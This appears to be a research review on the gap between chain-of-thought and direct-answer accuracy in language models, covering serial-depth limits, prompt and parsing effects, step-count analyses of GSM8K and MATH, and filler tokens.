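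### Where written steps help

Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper had tried several prompts, they took the best one for each condition. Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

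They then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models. The averages over all the models were:

| Type of question | Direct | With steps | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning, such as reading comprehension | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The maths gap would be larger without GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Every model scored between 18% and 29% on it in both conditions, about the same as guessing.

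Much of the gain on knowledge questions also came from arithmetic. Sprague and colleagues divided the MMLU exam into items where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply, and items where it didn't. They report that items with the sign account for as much as 95% of the gain, but across the 14 models the share ran from 10% to 100%, with a median of about 62%. For Llama 3.1 70B the share was 94%, but its whole gain was only 1.9 points. On MMLU Pro, a harder version with more calculation, the median was about 89%. Even 62% is a large share, since only about a tenth of MMLU items had an equals sign. But the split can't be used to predict which questions will benefit, because it depends on the model's reply as well as the question.

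### Planning and calculation

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which one the written steps helped with. The model first wrote a Python program that set out the solution to a GSM8K problem. It then either gave the answer immediately, worked through the program in steps, or handed the program to a Python interpreter.

| GSM8K accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
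|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.1% | 39.1% | 32.8% |
| Program, then immediate answer | 19.6% | 42.2% | 39.3% |
| Program, then steps | 78.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Program, then Python | 80.3% | 94.4% | 90.5% |
| Steps without a program | 86.4% | 96.1% | 94.2% |

Writing a plan before answering raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 3 points, compared with 57 points for ordinary written steps. The plans were good, since 94.4% of them gave the right answer when Python ran them, but the model often couldn't carry them out without writing the steps. Python's advantage over written steps appears on GSM8K-Hard, which has the GSM8K problems with larger numbers. The model scored 68.0% there with Python and 47.8% with ordinary steps, so written steps are fairly unreliable for arithmetic with large numbers.

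This seems to contradict Wei and colleagues, who thought LaMDA had trouble turning the question into an equation. The results probably differ because the models do. When Wei and colleagues corrected the arithmetic in LaMDA's steps with an external calculator, its GSM8K score rose by only 3.5 points, so most of its remaining errors were not in arithmetic. By 2024, even fairly small models could set up these problems and needed the steps mainly for the arithmetic.

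Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, confirmed this for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They scored separately whether a model could express a problem as a formula and whether it could calculate the result, and found that calculation was by far the main limit on direct-answer accuracy. By copying activations from one problem to another, they also showed that the model works out the formula before calculating, within a single forward pass. A model answering the cookie problem directly may therefore work out the right formula and still fail to compute 6.

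Other work suggests that the written numbers themselves matter. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) studied multi-digit multiplication and dynamic programming, a method that fills in a table of partial results. Models did about as well with only the tokens that held intermediate results as with the full chain of thought. When the researchers changed one of those values at random, the later steps and the answer changed to match.

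*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examines whether a model already has its sub-answers before it starts to write. An earlier study had trained probes, simple classifiers that read a value from the activations, on small sets of linked equations. Before the written steps, the probes found the sub-answer 51% of the time and the final answer 18% of the time, compared with at least 95% during the steps. The new paper's figures for the period before the steps were higher, at 64% and 32%, so the model seems to have some of the information early. It apparently doesn't use that information, because in a check of 40 pairs of problems, replacing the activations that might hold the early sub-answer never changed the sub-answer the model later wrote.

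### Storage and computation arrive together

The main objection to the second view is that a written step adds both a stored result and more computation. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) describes each token as something a model must generate to keep a result, and notes that some of the benefit may come from the extra computation and not from the content of the tokens. The gap is the difference between a condition with neither and a condition with both, so it can't show which one helped.

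*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares these explanations and concludes that the content of the written steps matters and their length doesn't. Some older results are consistent with this. LaMDA gained nothing from writing dots, and Llama 3.1 70B gained almost nothing from writing out a whole program before it answered. In Sprague and colleagues' data on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an average of 1,237 characters before its answer and scored 83.5%, compared with 84.4% when it answered directly. On GSM8K, it wrote only 719 characters, and its score rose from 37.0% to 85.6%.

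Extra computation may still contribute to the gap. Everyday questions may need too little computation for extra passes to help. LaMDA wasn't trained to use dots, and some recent models do gain from filler tokens. Extra computation and written steps may also help each other. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that running a model's layers through one additional loop complements written reasoning instead of replacing it, perhaps because the loop improves each step while the writing divides the problem into steps.

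A full test would need two more conditions, one with extra passes but no stored results and one with stored results but no extra passes. Filler dots come close to the first. The second is harder because a model has to run a pass to produce each result it stores. A tester could put the intermediate results in the prompt, but that would do part of the problem for the model. The gap also may not divide into fixed shares for passes and stored results. If a pass helps mainly by reading the last result and writing the next, then passes alone might add nothing to a model's score and stored results alone might add little, while the two together add 60 points.

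## Third view: the gap shows how the question was asked

A model may score low on direct answers because it is bad at answering in that form, since neither human text nor chat-model training gives it much practice at following a word problem with a bare number. The first two views assume instead that the model couldn't work out the answers without writing. Kurtulush accepts this as a limitation, since all three models had learned to write out their reasoning and the short limit on direct replies suppresses the habit. Direct-answer accuracy may therefore understate what a forward pass can do.

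Chain-of-thought accuracy is open to similar doubts, since a model may write good or bad steps depending on the prompt. Both scores also depend on the length limit and on the program that extracts the answers.

### One phrase and 69 points

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples that Wei and colleagues had used and simply began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step." A second prompt then asked for the answer. With a version of InstructGPT, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. On MultiArith, a set of 600 easier word problems, it rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. They then tried 15 other phrases on MultiArith, including these:

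| Phrase at the start of the reply | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| No phrase (direct answer) | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

The best and worst phrases are 69 points apart. The choice matters a lot even among phrases that encourage reasoning. A tester who picked "The answer is after the proof." would have measured a gap of 28 points instead of 61.

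The model received no training between these runs, so the prompts elicited an existing ability to solve nearly four in five of the problems. But the successful phrases worked by getting the model to write steps, and accuracy was between 9.3% and 18.8% with each of the seven misleading or irrelevant ones. The experiment shows that a prompt can get the model to reason in writing, but not that the model could have solved the same problems without doing so.

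### Scores below guessing

Kojima and colleagues also changed the words that ask for the answer. Their usual ending named the format, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is" or "The answer (arabic numerals) is". The alternative left out the words in brackets. The comparison below shows how the ending affected four tests, with the gaps calculated from the scores. Two of the tests are StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, and Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone.

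| Test | Direct, format named | Direct, plain ending | Gap, format named | Gap, plain ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 12.7% | 54.3% | 42.1 | −2.0 |
| Coin Flip | 12.8% | 53.8% | 78.6 | 34.0 |
| MultiArith | 17.7% | 22.7% | 61.0 | 56.6 |
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 12.5% | 30.3 | 28.0 |

On StrategyQA, three words account for the entire gap. A model that guesses should get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so a score of 13% probably means that most replies contained no readable yes or no. The plain ending seems to have fixed this and raised accuracy to roughly chance. On the two sets of word problems, the same change moved the gap by only two to four points.

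*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports similarly odd results for Kimi-K2.5, which scored 3% at judging reviews and 2% on GSM8K when answering directly. To check whether the format was the cause, the paper then tried three direct prompts: a plain request for "positive" or "negative", a stricter one that specified exactly one word, and a system message that demanded one word. Kimi scored 0% with all three. MiniMax-M2.5, another large model, scored 0% or 1% on the reviews. The paper therefore rules out format as the cause.

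This conclusion is hard to accept for the reviews. Judging whether "very, very slow" is praise doesn't take a long chain of dependent steps, and other models in the same study did about as well without steps. The gap on the reviews was −5 points for Claude Opus 4.6, −1 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and +6 for GPT-OSS-120B. So a limit on serial depth doesn't explain Kimi's failure. To score 3% by choosing labels, a model would have to recognise the sentiment almost every time and then give the opposite answer. Empty, cut-off or unreadable replies are a much more likely explanation. The three prompts couldn't rule them out, because all three required a bare answer, and that requirement may be what spoils the replies.

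The paper's own figures also give reason for doubt. MiniMax scored 89.7% on the reviews with steps and had a gap of 69 points, which implies a direct score of about 21%. Yet it later scored at most 1% on three prompts, one of which had the same wording as the original. Something other than the model's ability to judge a review must have changed between the two runs.

The other reason comes from a test in which researchers gave a model the question and one sentence of its earlier reasoning. On GSM8K, 90.9% of Kimi's sentences were each enough for it to reach the same answer again. If Kimi was answering these prompts directly, it could evidently do most of the remaining arithmetic without writing it out, and 2% badly understates its ability. If it was writing out new steps, it fell back on them whenever the prompt left room, and the 2% shows what happens when the prompt doesn't. Either way,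 2% is a poor estimate of what Kimi can compute in a forward pass.

An earlier model in the family also did far better without reasoning, though on a different task. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that Kimi K2 0905, with reasoning turned off, got 70.2% of additions and 23.2% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits. A model with that record should solve more than 2% of grade-school problems.

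### Length limits and answer extraction

Huang and Liu (2026), in *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, show how a direct-answer score can fall to zero without any failure to compute. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 65 maths problems in six conditions, with a limit of 32 tokens per reply. When the instruction allowed the model to continue a derivation, none of its 390 replies contained a valid final answer, because it used all 32 tokens on working. When the instruction was to answer in a single line with no explanation, all 390 replies had the right format and the scoring program could read 389 of them. These figures count answers whether or not they were correct, but a tester who used the first instruction would have recorded 0% accuracy.

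Kurtulush used the same 32-token limit on GSM8K and defends it by pointing out that models scored between 68% and 95% on multiple-choice tests under it. Those scores show that 32 tokens are enough for a letter, but they are weaker evidence for word problems, where a model is more likely to start with an equation. Only 0.46% of the direct replies were unreadable (leaving out a programming test), but a program looking for a number could still pick up an intermediate result from an unfinished calculation and mark it wrong.

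Token limits affect chain-of-thought accuracy too. In Huang and Liu's main experiment, 198 of 800 first attempts hit the 1,024-token limit before reaching an answer. When the researchers gave the model its unfinished draft and asked for the final value, it got 67 of the 198 right, compared with 18 when it saw only the question. Ordinary scoring would have counted those 67 problems, 8% of the full set, as failures of written reasoning.

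The form of the question also matters. On the same 198 problems, showing the model a list of candidate answers raised its direct score from 9.1% to 46.5%, even though it still had to write out the value rather than a letter. Some of that gain must come from guessing and elimination, but the result still makes the gap on a multiple-choice test a poor guide to the gap on open questions.

Scoring programs can also create or erase a gap by themselves. Kurtulush found two such errors in an early draft and corrected them:

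| Test | The error | Result before correction | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | The program took the first capital letter from A to D that stood alone, so a reply that went through the options in order counted as "A" | Written steps appeared to do serious harm | Gaps between 0 and 4.6 points |
| HumanEval (writing short Python functions), Qwen-2.5-32B | The program left special marker tokens in the code, so correct functions crashed | Direct score of 15.9% | Direct score of 62.2%, and a gap of 23.2 points |

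The first error had produced the draft's main finding, that written steps hurt on easy questions. Kurtulush writes that both errors lowered the direct scores, but the first must mainly have lowered the scores with steps, or it couldn't have made steps look harmful. The second error made steps look more helpful than they were. If the score with steps was already 85.4%, as in the corrected version, the error widened the gap from 23 points to about 70. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* had a similar problem with a test that sorts news stories by topic. The scoring program matched category names mentioned in passing, and fixing it raised Claude's accuracy from 27% to 86%.

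A tester can catch such errors by reading a sample of replies, particularly when a score is below chance or a gap is surprisingly large. Correcting both errors left Kurtulush's maths gaps of 54 to 68 points unchanged.

### Direct prompts that let steps through

Bad formats and broken parsers usually make the direct score too low. If a model writes steps when it was supposed to answer directly, the direct score is too high and the gap is too small.

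Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, tested six reasoning models on competition maths, science and programming. The models averaged 71.8% with full thinking, 36.3% with the thinking removed, and 37.4% with a separate prompt that asked for an answer without a reasoning trace. The close match between the last two figures is weak evidence that wording hardly matters, because the models very probably wrote out steps in both conditions. The condition with thinking removed still allowed 4,096 tokens for the answer and told the models to reason step by step. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.6% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, with its thinking removed and 80.0% with the direct prompt. Under a 64-token limit, Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of the same size, solved only 16.8% of the problems that Kurtulush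 took from the same benchmark.

This seems to be common. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep writing visible reasoning after their thinking mode is switched off, more often when the answer is open-ended than when it is yes/no or multiple choice. Word problems have open-ended answers, so the thinking switch is least reliable on them. An earlier paper, *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), found that GPT-4 wrote almost as many arithmetic expressions when it wasn't asked for steps as when it was, while other models wrote fewer when they weren't asked.

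A default prompt, which only asks the question, is a poor substitute for a direct one. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared the two with a step-by-step prompt on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, with each question asked 25 times per condition. The direct prompt told the model to answer "without any explanation or thinking". The default prompt left out this instruction and the required answer format, and in most cases the model wrote some brief reasoning before answering.

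The step-by-step prompt improved on direct answers by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and a statistically insignificant 4.4% for GPT-4o mini. For models with built-in reasoning, the change was about 3% in either direction, presumably because they reason before replying whichever prompt they get. These are science questions, so the small gains are weak evidence about the gap on word problems.

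The gap also depends on how the 25 trials are scored. With the step-by-step prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score rose by at least 4.4%, but the share of questions it got right all 25 times fell by 17.2%. The written steps helped it with hard questions but caused occasional errors on questions it had always got right. Testing each question only once can't reveal this loss of consistency.

Default prompts may also explain some reports that written steps don't help, because models can write steps without being asked. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024) compared step-by-step prompts with unmodified ones, and the largest gain on any benchmark, pooled over all models, was 2.78 points. However, it found no significant gain even where the unmodified prompts produced short replies, so unrequested steps can't fully explain the result.

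### How much of a large gap wording can explain

GSM8K gaps are often 50 points or more, and changing the prompt has a much smaller effect on word problems. Kojima and colleagues found that two solved examples in the prompt nearly doubled the direct score on MultiArith, from 17.7% to 33.7%, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the format had held the model back. But eight examples gave only 33.8%. On GSM8K, two examples raised the direct score from 10.4% to 15.6%, and eight raised it no further. If the model mainly needed to learn what kind of reply the tester wanted, it had learned this after two examples and still got five in six GSM8K problems wrong. The examples also raised chain-of-thought accuracy, so the gap on MultiArith barely changed, from 61 points to 59.

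Comparing studies gives another estimate of how much wording matters. Mehrafarin and Konstas, Kurtulush, and Sprague and colleagues all tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, with different prompts and scoring, and their direct-answer scores differ by less than 10 points. The highest direct-answer score is still 55 points below the lowest chain-of-thought score. If some of the direct answers included reasoning steps, the true gap would be even larger. So if wording explains this gap, a prompt that closes it would have to be quite unlike the ones these three groups used.

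People who favour the elicitation view can accept these results but interpret them differently. The experiments tried only a few prompts, which may not be enough to override a habit that a model acquired over its whole training. Kurtulush didn't even test a strict instruction to answer in one token. Prompts are also only one way to bring out an ability. Mehrafarin and Konstas changed a model's internal activations and got direct answers that were more accurate than its answers with written steps over 25 tasks. The failure of ordinary prompts to close the gap is good evidence that careless wording didn't cause it, but weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

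## Does the gap grow with the number of dependent steps?

If the gap comes from how the tester asked the question, it should be about the same for short and long problems. Suppose asking for a bare answer spoils 40% of otherwise correct replies, regardless of problem length. A model that solves 95% of both two-step and eight-step problems with chain of thought will then solve 57% of each directly, a gap of 38 points. If the gap instead comes from a limit on how much the model can compute in one forward pass, it should be almost zero for problems that fit in one pass and large for those that don't.

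The view that the gap measures what written steps add also predicts a widening gap, but without any fixed limit. Let p be the chance that a model gets a step right without writing it and q the chance when it does write it. For a problem with k steps, and assuming that every step has to be right,

gap = q^k − p^k

If per-step accuracy is q = 0.98 with chain of thought and p = 0.75 without it, the gap is 23 points for one step, 40 for two, 61 for four and 75 for eight. By 32 steps it has shrunk to 52 points, because long written solutions go wrong too. A widening gap is evidence against a pure prompt effect, but it doesn't show that there is a limit on how many steps the model can do without writing them out. A sudden fall in direct-answer accuracy at some length would be better evidence of a limit, especially if only dependent steps caused it.

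### Word problems sorted by length

Kurtulush ran the most direct test of this on ordinary word problems, giving three models 800 items from each benchmark (164 from the programming test). Kurtulush registered the hypotheses in May 2026, after seeing Qwen-2.5-7B's overall scores on GSM8K and MMLU but before breaking any results down by length. One hypothesis was that the gap grows with depth. Another was that chain of thought would not help on MMLU, but all three models scored slightly higher with it.

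The GSM8K solutions mark each calculation so that a calculator can check it, and Kurtulush used the number of marks as the number of steps. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B, with the numbers of correct answers worked out from the percentages:

| Steps | Items | Right directly | Right with steps | Direct | With steps | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 26 | 47 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 43.7 |
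| 2–3 | 444 | 239 | 421 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 41.0 |
| 4–6 | 294 | 53 | 269 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 73.5 |
| 7 or more | 14 | 1 | 13 | 7.1% | 92.9% | 85.8 |
| All | 800 | 319 | 750 | 39.9% | 93.8% | 53.9 |

The headline gap of 53.9 points describes neither the short problems nor the long ones. On the 492 items with up to three steps, the model got 265 right directly and 468 with steps, a gap of 41 points. On the 308 longer items it got 54 and 282, a gap of 74 points. The headline is the average of these two, weighted by how many items of each kind the test happens to contain:

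0.615 × 41.3 + 0.385 × 74.0 = 53.9

The same model with the same prompts would have a gap of about 45 points if one item in ten had more than three steps, and about 71 points if nine in ten did. Two benchmarks can therefore give quite different gaps for one model just because their problems differ in the number of steps.

Almost all of the widening came from a drop in direct-answer accuracy, since chain-of-thought accuracy fell only from 95% on the shorter items to 92% on the longer ones. Written steps removed 89% of the direct-answer errors on the shorter items and 90% on the longer ones, so the gap grew because the longer items had more errors to remove.

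The fall in direct-answer accuracy is also abrupt. If unwritten steps failed independently, a model that got 54% of one-step problems right would get about 29% of two-step problems right, but Qwen-2.5-32B stayed at 54% up to three steps and then dropped to 18%. This suggests a limit of around three or four steps. A model with 64 layers might have room for many more, so the limit is more likely to come from training than from the number of layers. But each group covers several step counts, so a sudden drop between three and four steps could look the same as a steady decline from three to six.

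The 32-token limit on direct replies could also by itself make the gap grow with the number of steps. A model that starts its "direct" answer with an equation can finish a one-step calculation in 32 tokens but not a six-step one, and the scoring program may take an intermediate number as the final answer and mark it wrong. The prompt could therefore hurt long problems more than short ones, so we can't rule out elicitation from the trend in the table without reading the replies.

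### The same trend on other tests

Kurtulush measured the depth of MATH competition problems by counting equations. Qwen-2.5-32B's direct-answer accuracy fell steadily from 45.5% at one equation to 15.4% at seven or more, while its chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.7%, so the gap grew from 43 points to 67. The models also wrote more on the deeper problems, averaging 839 tokens compared with 558 on one-equation problems, which may be how they kept their chain-of-thought accuracy up.

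The third set of results, for the programming test HumanEval, appears to be wrong. Kurtulush reports direct scores of 28.6%, 17.7% and 0.0% as the code becomes more deeply nested. These groups had 21, 113 and 29 programs, so the model got 26 programs right out of 164, or 15.9%, which is the faulty score from the early draft. The breakdown by depth was evidently never updated, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

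The paper also reports a correlation of 0.66 between depth and gap across all the benchmarks and models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the paper gave each benchmark one of only two depth values, 4 for the maths and programming tests and 1 for the multiple-choice ones. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the finding that written steps help more with maths than with multiple-choice questions.

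### A gap of 44 points at one step

The 44-point gap on one-step problems, in the first row of the table, is the hardest figure to reconcile with the computational-limit view. These problems have no dependent steps to chain together, so a 64-layer network should have enough depth to solve them.

Chance can't explain the gap. With 48 items, the 95% confidence interval for the direct score runs from about 40% to 67%, and even at 67% the gap would be about 30 points.

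Errors in the step labels are a more likely explanation. GSM8K problems are supposed to take at least two steps, so there shouldn't be any one-step items. Presumably some solutions put two operations inside one calculator mark, or leave one unmarked. This would explain why the model scored almost the same on "one-step" items as on those with two or three. But a similar puzzle remains, because a gap of 41 points on 444 items with two or three steps is still large for a network of this depth.

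Reading the problem may take up some of the depth, because the model has to work out which numbers matter and what to do with them before it can calculate anything. *WMIP* (2026), a test in which models keep track of quantities through a series of updates, gives some idea of how much this lowers accuracy. Across all its models, accuracy was 84.9% on single-step arithmetic but 52.4% when the quantity had changed once and the model had to follow it through the text. It was 32.2% with two updates and 18.2% with four or more.

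A single operation can also contain many dependent steps, as long multiplication does. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* found that models without reasoning were excellent at addition and averages but very poor at multiplication and division. It also found that reasoning models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for one calculation. Those calculations required far more precision than grade-school problems do, so the steps within single operations probably explain only a small part of the 44 points.

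The remaining factor is the answer format. If requiring a bare number lowers the model's accuracy by about 40 points on every problem, then length accounts for only the extra 33 points on the 308 longer items, or about 13 of the 54 points averaged over the whole test. The step trend would then leave about 41 points of the headline figure unexplained. This split is crude because it assumes that short problems need no depth and that the two effects add up.

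Other tests don't have this problem at one step. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) gave models medical calculations with one, two or three steps:

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 95.5% | 84.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 96.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Difference in points | 0.5 | 9.5 | 25.0 |

This is much closer to what a computational limit predicts. However, a model may still write some working when its reasoning mode is off, so this isn't a clean comparison of direct answers with written steps. If Qwen3 wrote some working in that mode, the true gaps would probably be larger, including the gap at one step.

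### New names and numbers

Models may have seen GSM8K during training, but memorization isn't the main source of the gap, because Kurtulush still measured gaps of 60 to 65 points on the new problems in GSM-Symbolic. If chain-of-thought accuracy had depended mainly on remembered solutions, it would have dropped sharply on those problems. It fell by only 6.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 3.6 for Qwen-2.5-32B, and rose by 5.9 for Llama.

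Remembered answers would shrink the gap, because they raise the direct score. The direct score of Qwen-2.5-32B, the largest model, dropped by 9.5 points when the names and numbers changed, so memory may have hidden a little of its gap. Kurtulush reports the GSM-Symbolic scores only as totals, not by number of steps, so it's unclear whether the trend with depth holds after the change.

### Accuracy with steps falls too

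In GSM8K, chain-of-thought accuracy barely changes with length, but the problems are short. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) generates word problems of any length and controls the shape of the reasoning. Each solution is a tree with the given facts at the bottom and the answer at the top. The depth is the number of deductions on the longest path, and the width is the number of given facts.

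In a linear problem, each deduction uses at most one earlier result, so a model can use every result as soon as it has written it. A nonlinear problem has at least one deduction that uses more than one earlier result. For example, Isabella has 17 apples and Lucy has 10 more, so Lucy has 27. John has 11 and Emily has 19, a difference of 8. Lucy has more apples than Sam by that same difference, so Sam has 27 − 8 = 19. The model has to go back to the 27 after working out the 8.

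Opedal and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, with 400 problems at each level of difficulty. On linear problems with depths from 6 to 10, accuracy mostly fell moderately, and Llama 3 70B stayed nearly perfect. On nonlinear problems with depths from 3 to 6, the accuracy of all five models, including GPT-4o, fell towards zero. The number of facts doesn't explain the difference, because a nonlinear problem of depth 3 has ten given facts, the same as a linear one of depth 9, and in most cases the models did considerably worse on it. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two early reasoning models, did better, but the researchers could still build a set on which they scored 5% and 11%. Current models would surely do much better on these sets, but the same decline may start at a greater depth.

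Factors other than depth also hurt written reasoning. When Opedal and colleagues kept the depth at one and asked for the total of 7 to 11 quantities, most of the models did worse than on deep problems with the same number of sentences. Such a problem has little serial depth, because a network could add the numbers in pairs.

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, made longer problems by joining two GSM8K questions so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. A model that solves 90% of each set of questions separately should solve about 81% of the pairs. They measured how far models fell below this expected accuracy when writing out their steps. The shortfall was 1.1 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 for GPT-4o mini, although GPT-4o mini was nearly as good on the separate questions. It was 4.9 points for Llama 3 70B, 27.5 for Llama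 3 8B and 37.3 for Gemma 2 9B.

As a control, they left the first question in the prompt but made the second one independent of it. The four models they tested then did nearly as well on the second question as on its own. When the second question depended on the first, the models did worse on it, even if they had solved the first correctly. Dependence between steps therefore lowers accuracy even when the model's earlier result is available in the text, perhaps because small models have adapted to single questions in the GSM8K style.

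This makes the gap hard to interpret on long problems. If both scores are near zero, as they might be on the deepest nonlinear problems, the gap is also near zero, even though the model's ability to compute without writing hasn't improved. A gap that stops growing is therefore evidence against a limit only if chain-of-thought accuracy is still high. Even a high score may overstate how reliable the written steps are. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), which varies the number of required steps from 5 to 50 while keeping the type of task the same, found that 14.5% of correct answers followed reasoning that had left the correct path.

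### Training networks to answer directly

If the direct-answer prompt works against a habit of writing steps, one remedy is to use networks that never acquired the habit. In *Beyond Memorization*, Rodkin, Orel and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on rows of 20 cells, each on or off. A hidden rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. The network is given a series of rows and must infer the rule, then predict the row one to four steps ahead. None of the test rules appeared in training.

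A four-layer network that answered directly was 95% accurate at one step, 40% at two, and below 25% at three and four. Networks trained to write out the intermediate rows were nearly perfect up to four steps, so the gap grew from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points. The prompt can't have caused this, since the direct-answer networks had learned only to answer directly. Adding layers, up to about six, sharply raised accuracy on the longer predictions, while making the layers wider hardly helped. These results fit a limit on serial depth well, but the networks are tiny and probably use some of their layers to infer the rule, so the results can't show where the limit lies for a large language model.

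*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) tested small and large models on path-finding problems that required a controlled number of unwritten planning steps. Small transformers trained from scratch learned to do three steps, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in the prompt. A model trained on up to five steps could then carry out as many as eight, so models can execute more steps than they can discover from final answers alone. This supports the view that training largely sets the limit. The limit is also fairly high, which makes a shortage of layers an even less likely explanation for the 41-point gap on GSM8K problems with two or three steps.

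*SanSi* (2026) varied depth in another way, with a model that can run its layers several times before answering. In one of its tasks, each person says that another is lying or telling the truth, and the model must decide whether the last person is truthful. The model could follow chains of 3 people after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four. Qwen3.5-4B, which makes a single pass, reached a depth of 5 after longer training, but stayed at chance on chains longer than those it had trained on. Every problem contained as many irrelevant steps as relevant ones, so the model couldn't just use everything in the text. However, a network might shorten the chain by counting the lies and checking whether the number is even.

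*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) shows how badly such shortcuts can distort a result. It tested open models on chains of up to 128 rules, such as "if A then B", and asked whether the last statement was true. Most models scored close to 100% even at full length, including those that gave only short answers. But the correct answer was always "True", so a model could get every item right without following the chain. When a contradiction in the rules made "Indeterminate" the correct answer, the short-answer models scored almost zero. The number of links in a problem is an upper limit on the depth it requires, which may be much lower.

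### A test that would separate the views

To separate the three views, a tester would have to vary only the dependence between steps. For example, a problem with eight numbers and seven calculations has a longest chain of seven steps if each calculation uses the previous result, but three if the calculations combine the numbers in pairs. Both versions can have the same wording, length and size of numbers, and they have the same seven intermediate results. Mixing additions with multiplications would make it harder for the network to regroup a chain into pairs.

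A second comparison would keep the longest chain at three steps and increase the number of calculations from three to seven. The views predict different results:

| Change to the problem | Limit on serial depth | Benefit of written steps | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer chain, same number of calculations | Gap widens | Little change | Little change |
| More calculations, same longest chain | Little change | Gap widens | Little change |
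| Different direct prompt, same problem | Little change | Little change | Gap changes |

The comparisons would need about 500 items at each step count for a margin of error of around 4 points on each score, compared with about 14 for the 48 one-step items in GSM8K. They would also need a limit on direct replies that leaves room for a number but not an equation, and a separate count of unusable replies at each step count. In *WMIP*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hit the length limit on all 140 replies in the depth test, so its scores there show only the effect of that limit.

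It would also help to run the test on a model that can loop its layers. The prompt and weights would be the same with or without an extra loop, so if adding one changed the length at which direct-answer accuracy drops on the chained problems but left the score on the paired ones about the same, serial depth would be the cause.

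## How much of the gap closes without written steps?

Another way to find out what the gap consists of is to raise the direct-answer score while the model still writes no steps. Researchers have tried adding meaningless text before the answer, changing the model's internal activations, and training models to leave the steps out. A large gain would mean something different in each case:

| What the tester changes | What a large gain would show |
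|---|---|
| Text before the answer | A shortage of layers isn't the whole reason the model failed |
| Activations, with the same weights | The model already had the ability, provided the change doesn't supply the answer |
| Weights, through training | The architecture allows direct answers, whatever the original model could do |

### More room, same depth

*Filler tokens* are text irrelevant to the problem, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, that the tester places before the answer. The model runs all its layers on every input token, so filler gives it more positions at which to work on the question. Attention can then bring the results to the position where the answer appears.

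Filler doesn't make the computation any deeper. Layer 10 at one position can read only what layer 9 produced, at that position or an earlier one, so every route from the question to the answer climbs one layer at a time and ends at the top. A written step carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, but a dot is the same dot whatever the top layer worked out. For the 28 layers of Qwen-2.5-7B, counting from the end of the question gives these figures:

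| What comes before the answer | Layer runs | Longest chain of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 28 |
| 100 filler tokens | 2,828 | 28 |
| 100 written tokens | 2,828 | up to 2,828 |

As Pfau, Merrill and Bowman explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), a transformer stays within TC0, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, even with a polynomial number of filler tokens. But filler can help with problems that split into parallel parts. Their example is 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. One layer of attention can compare the items in pairs, but there are far more triples than pairs. With filler, each filler token can add one pair, and in the next layer it can check whether a third item cancels that sum. The tokens do this in parallel, so a few layers are enough.

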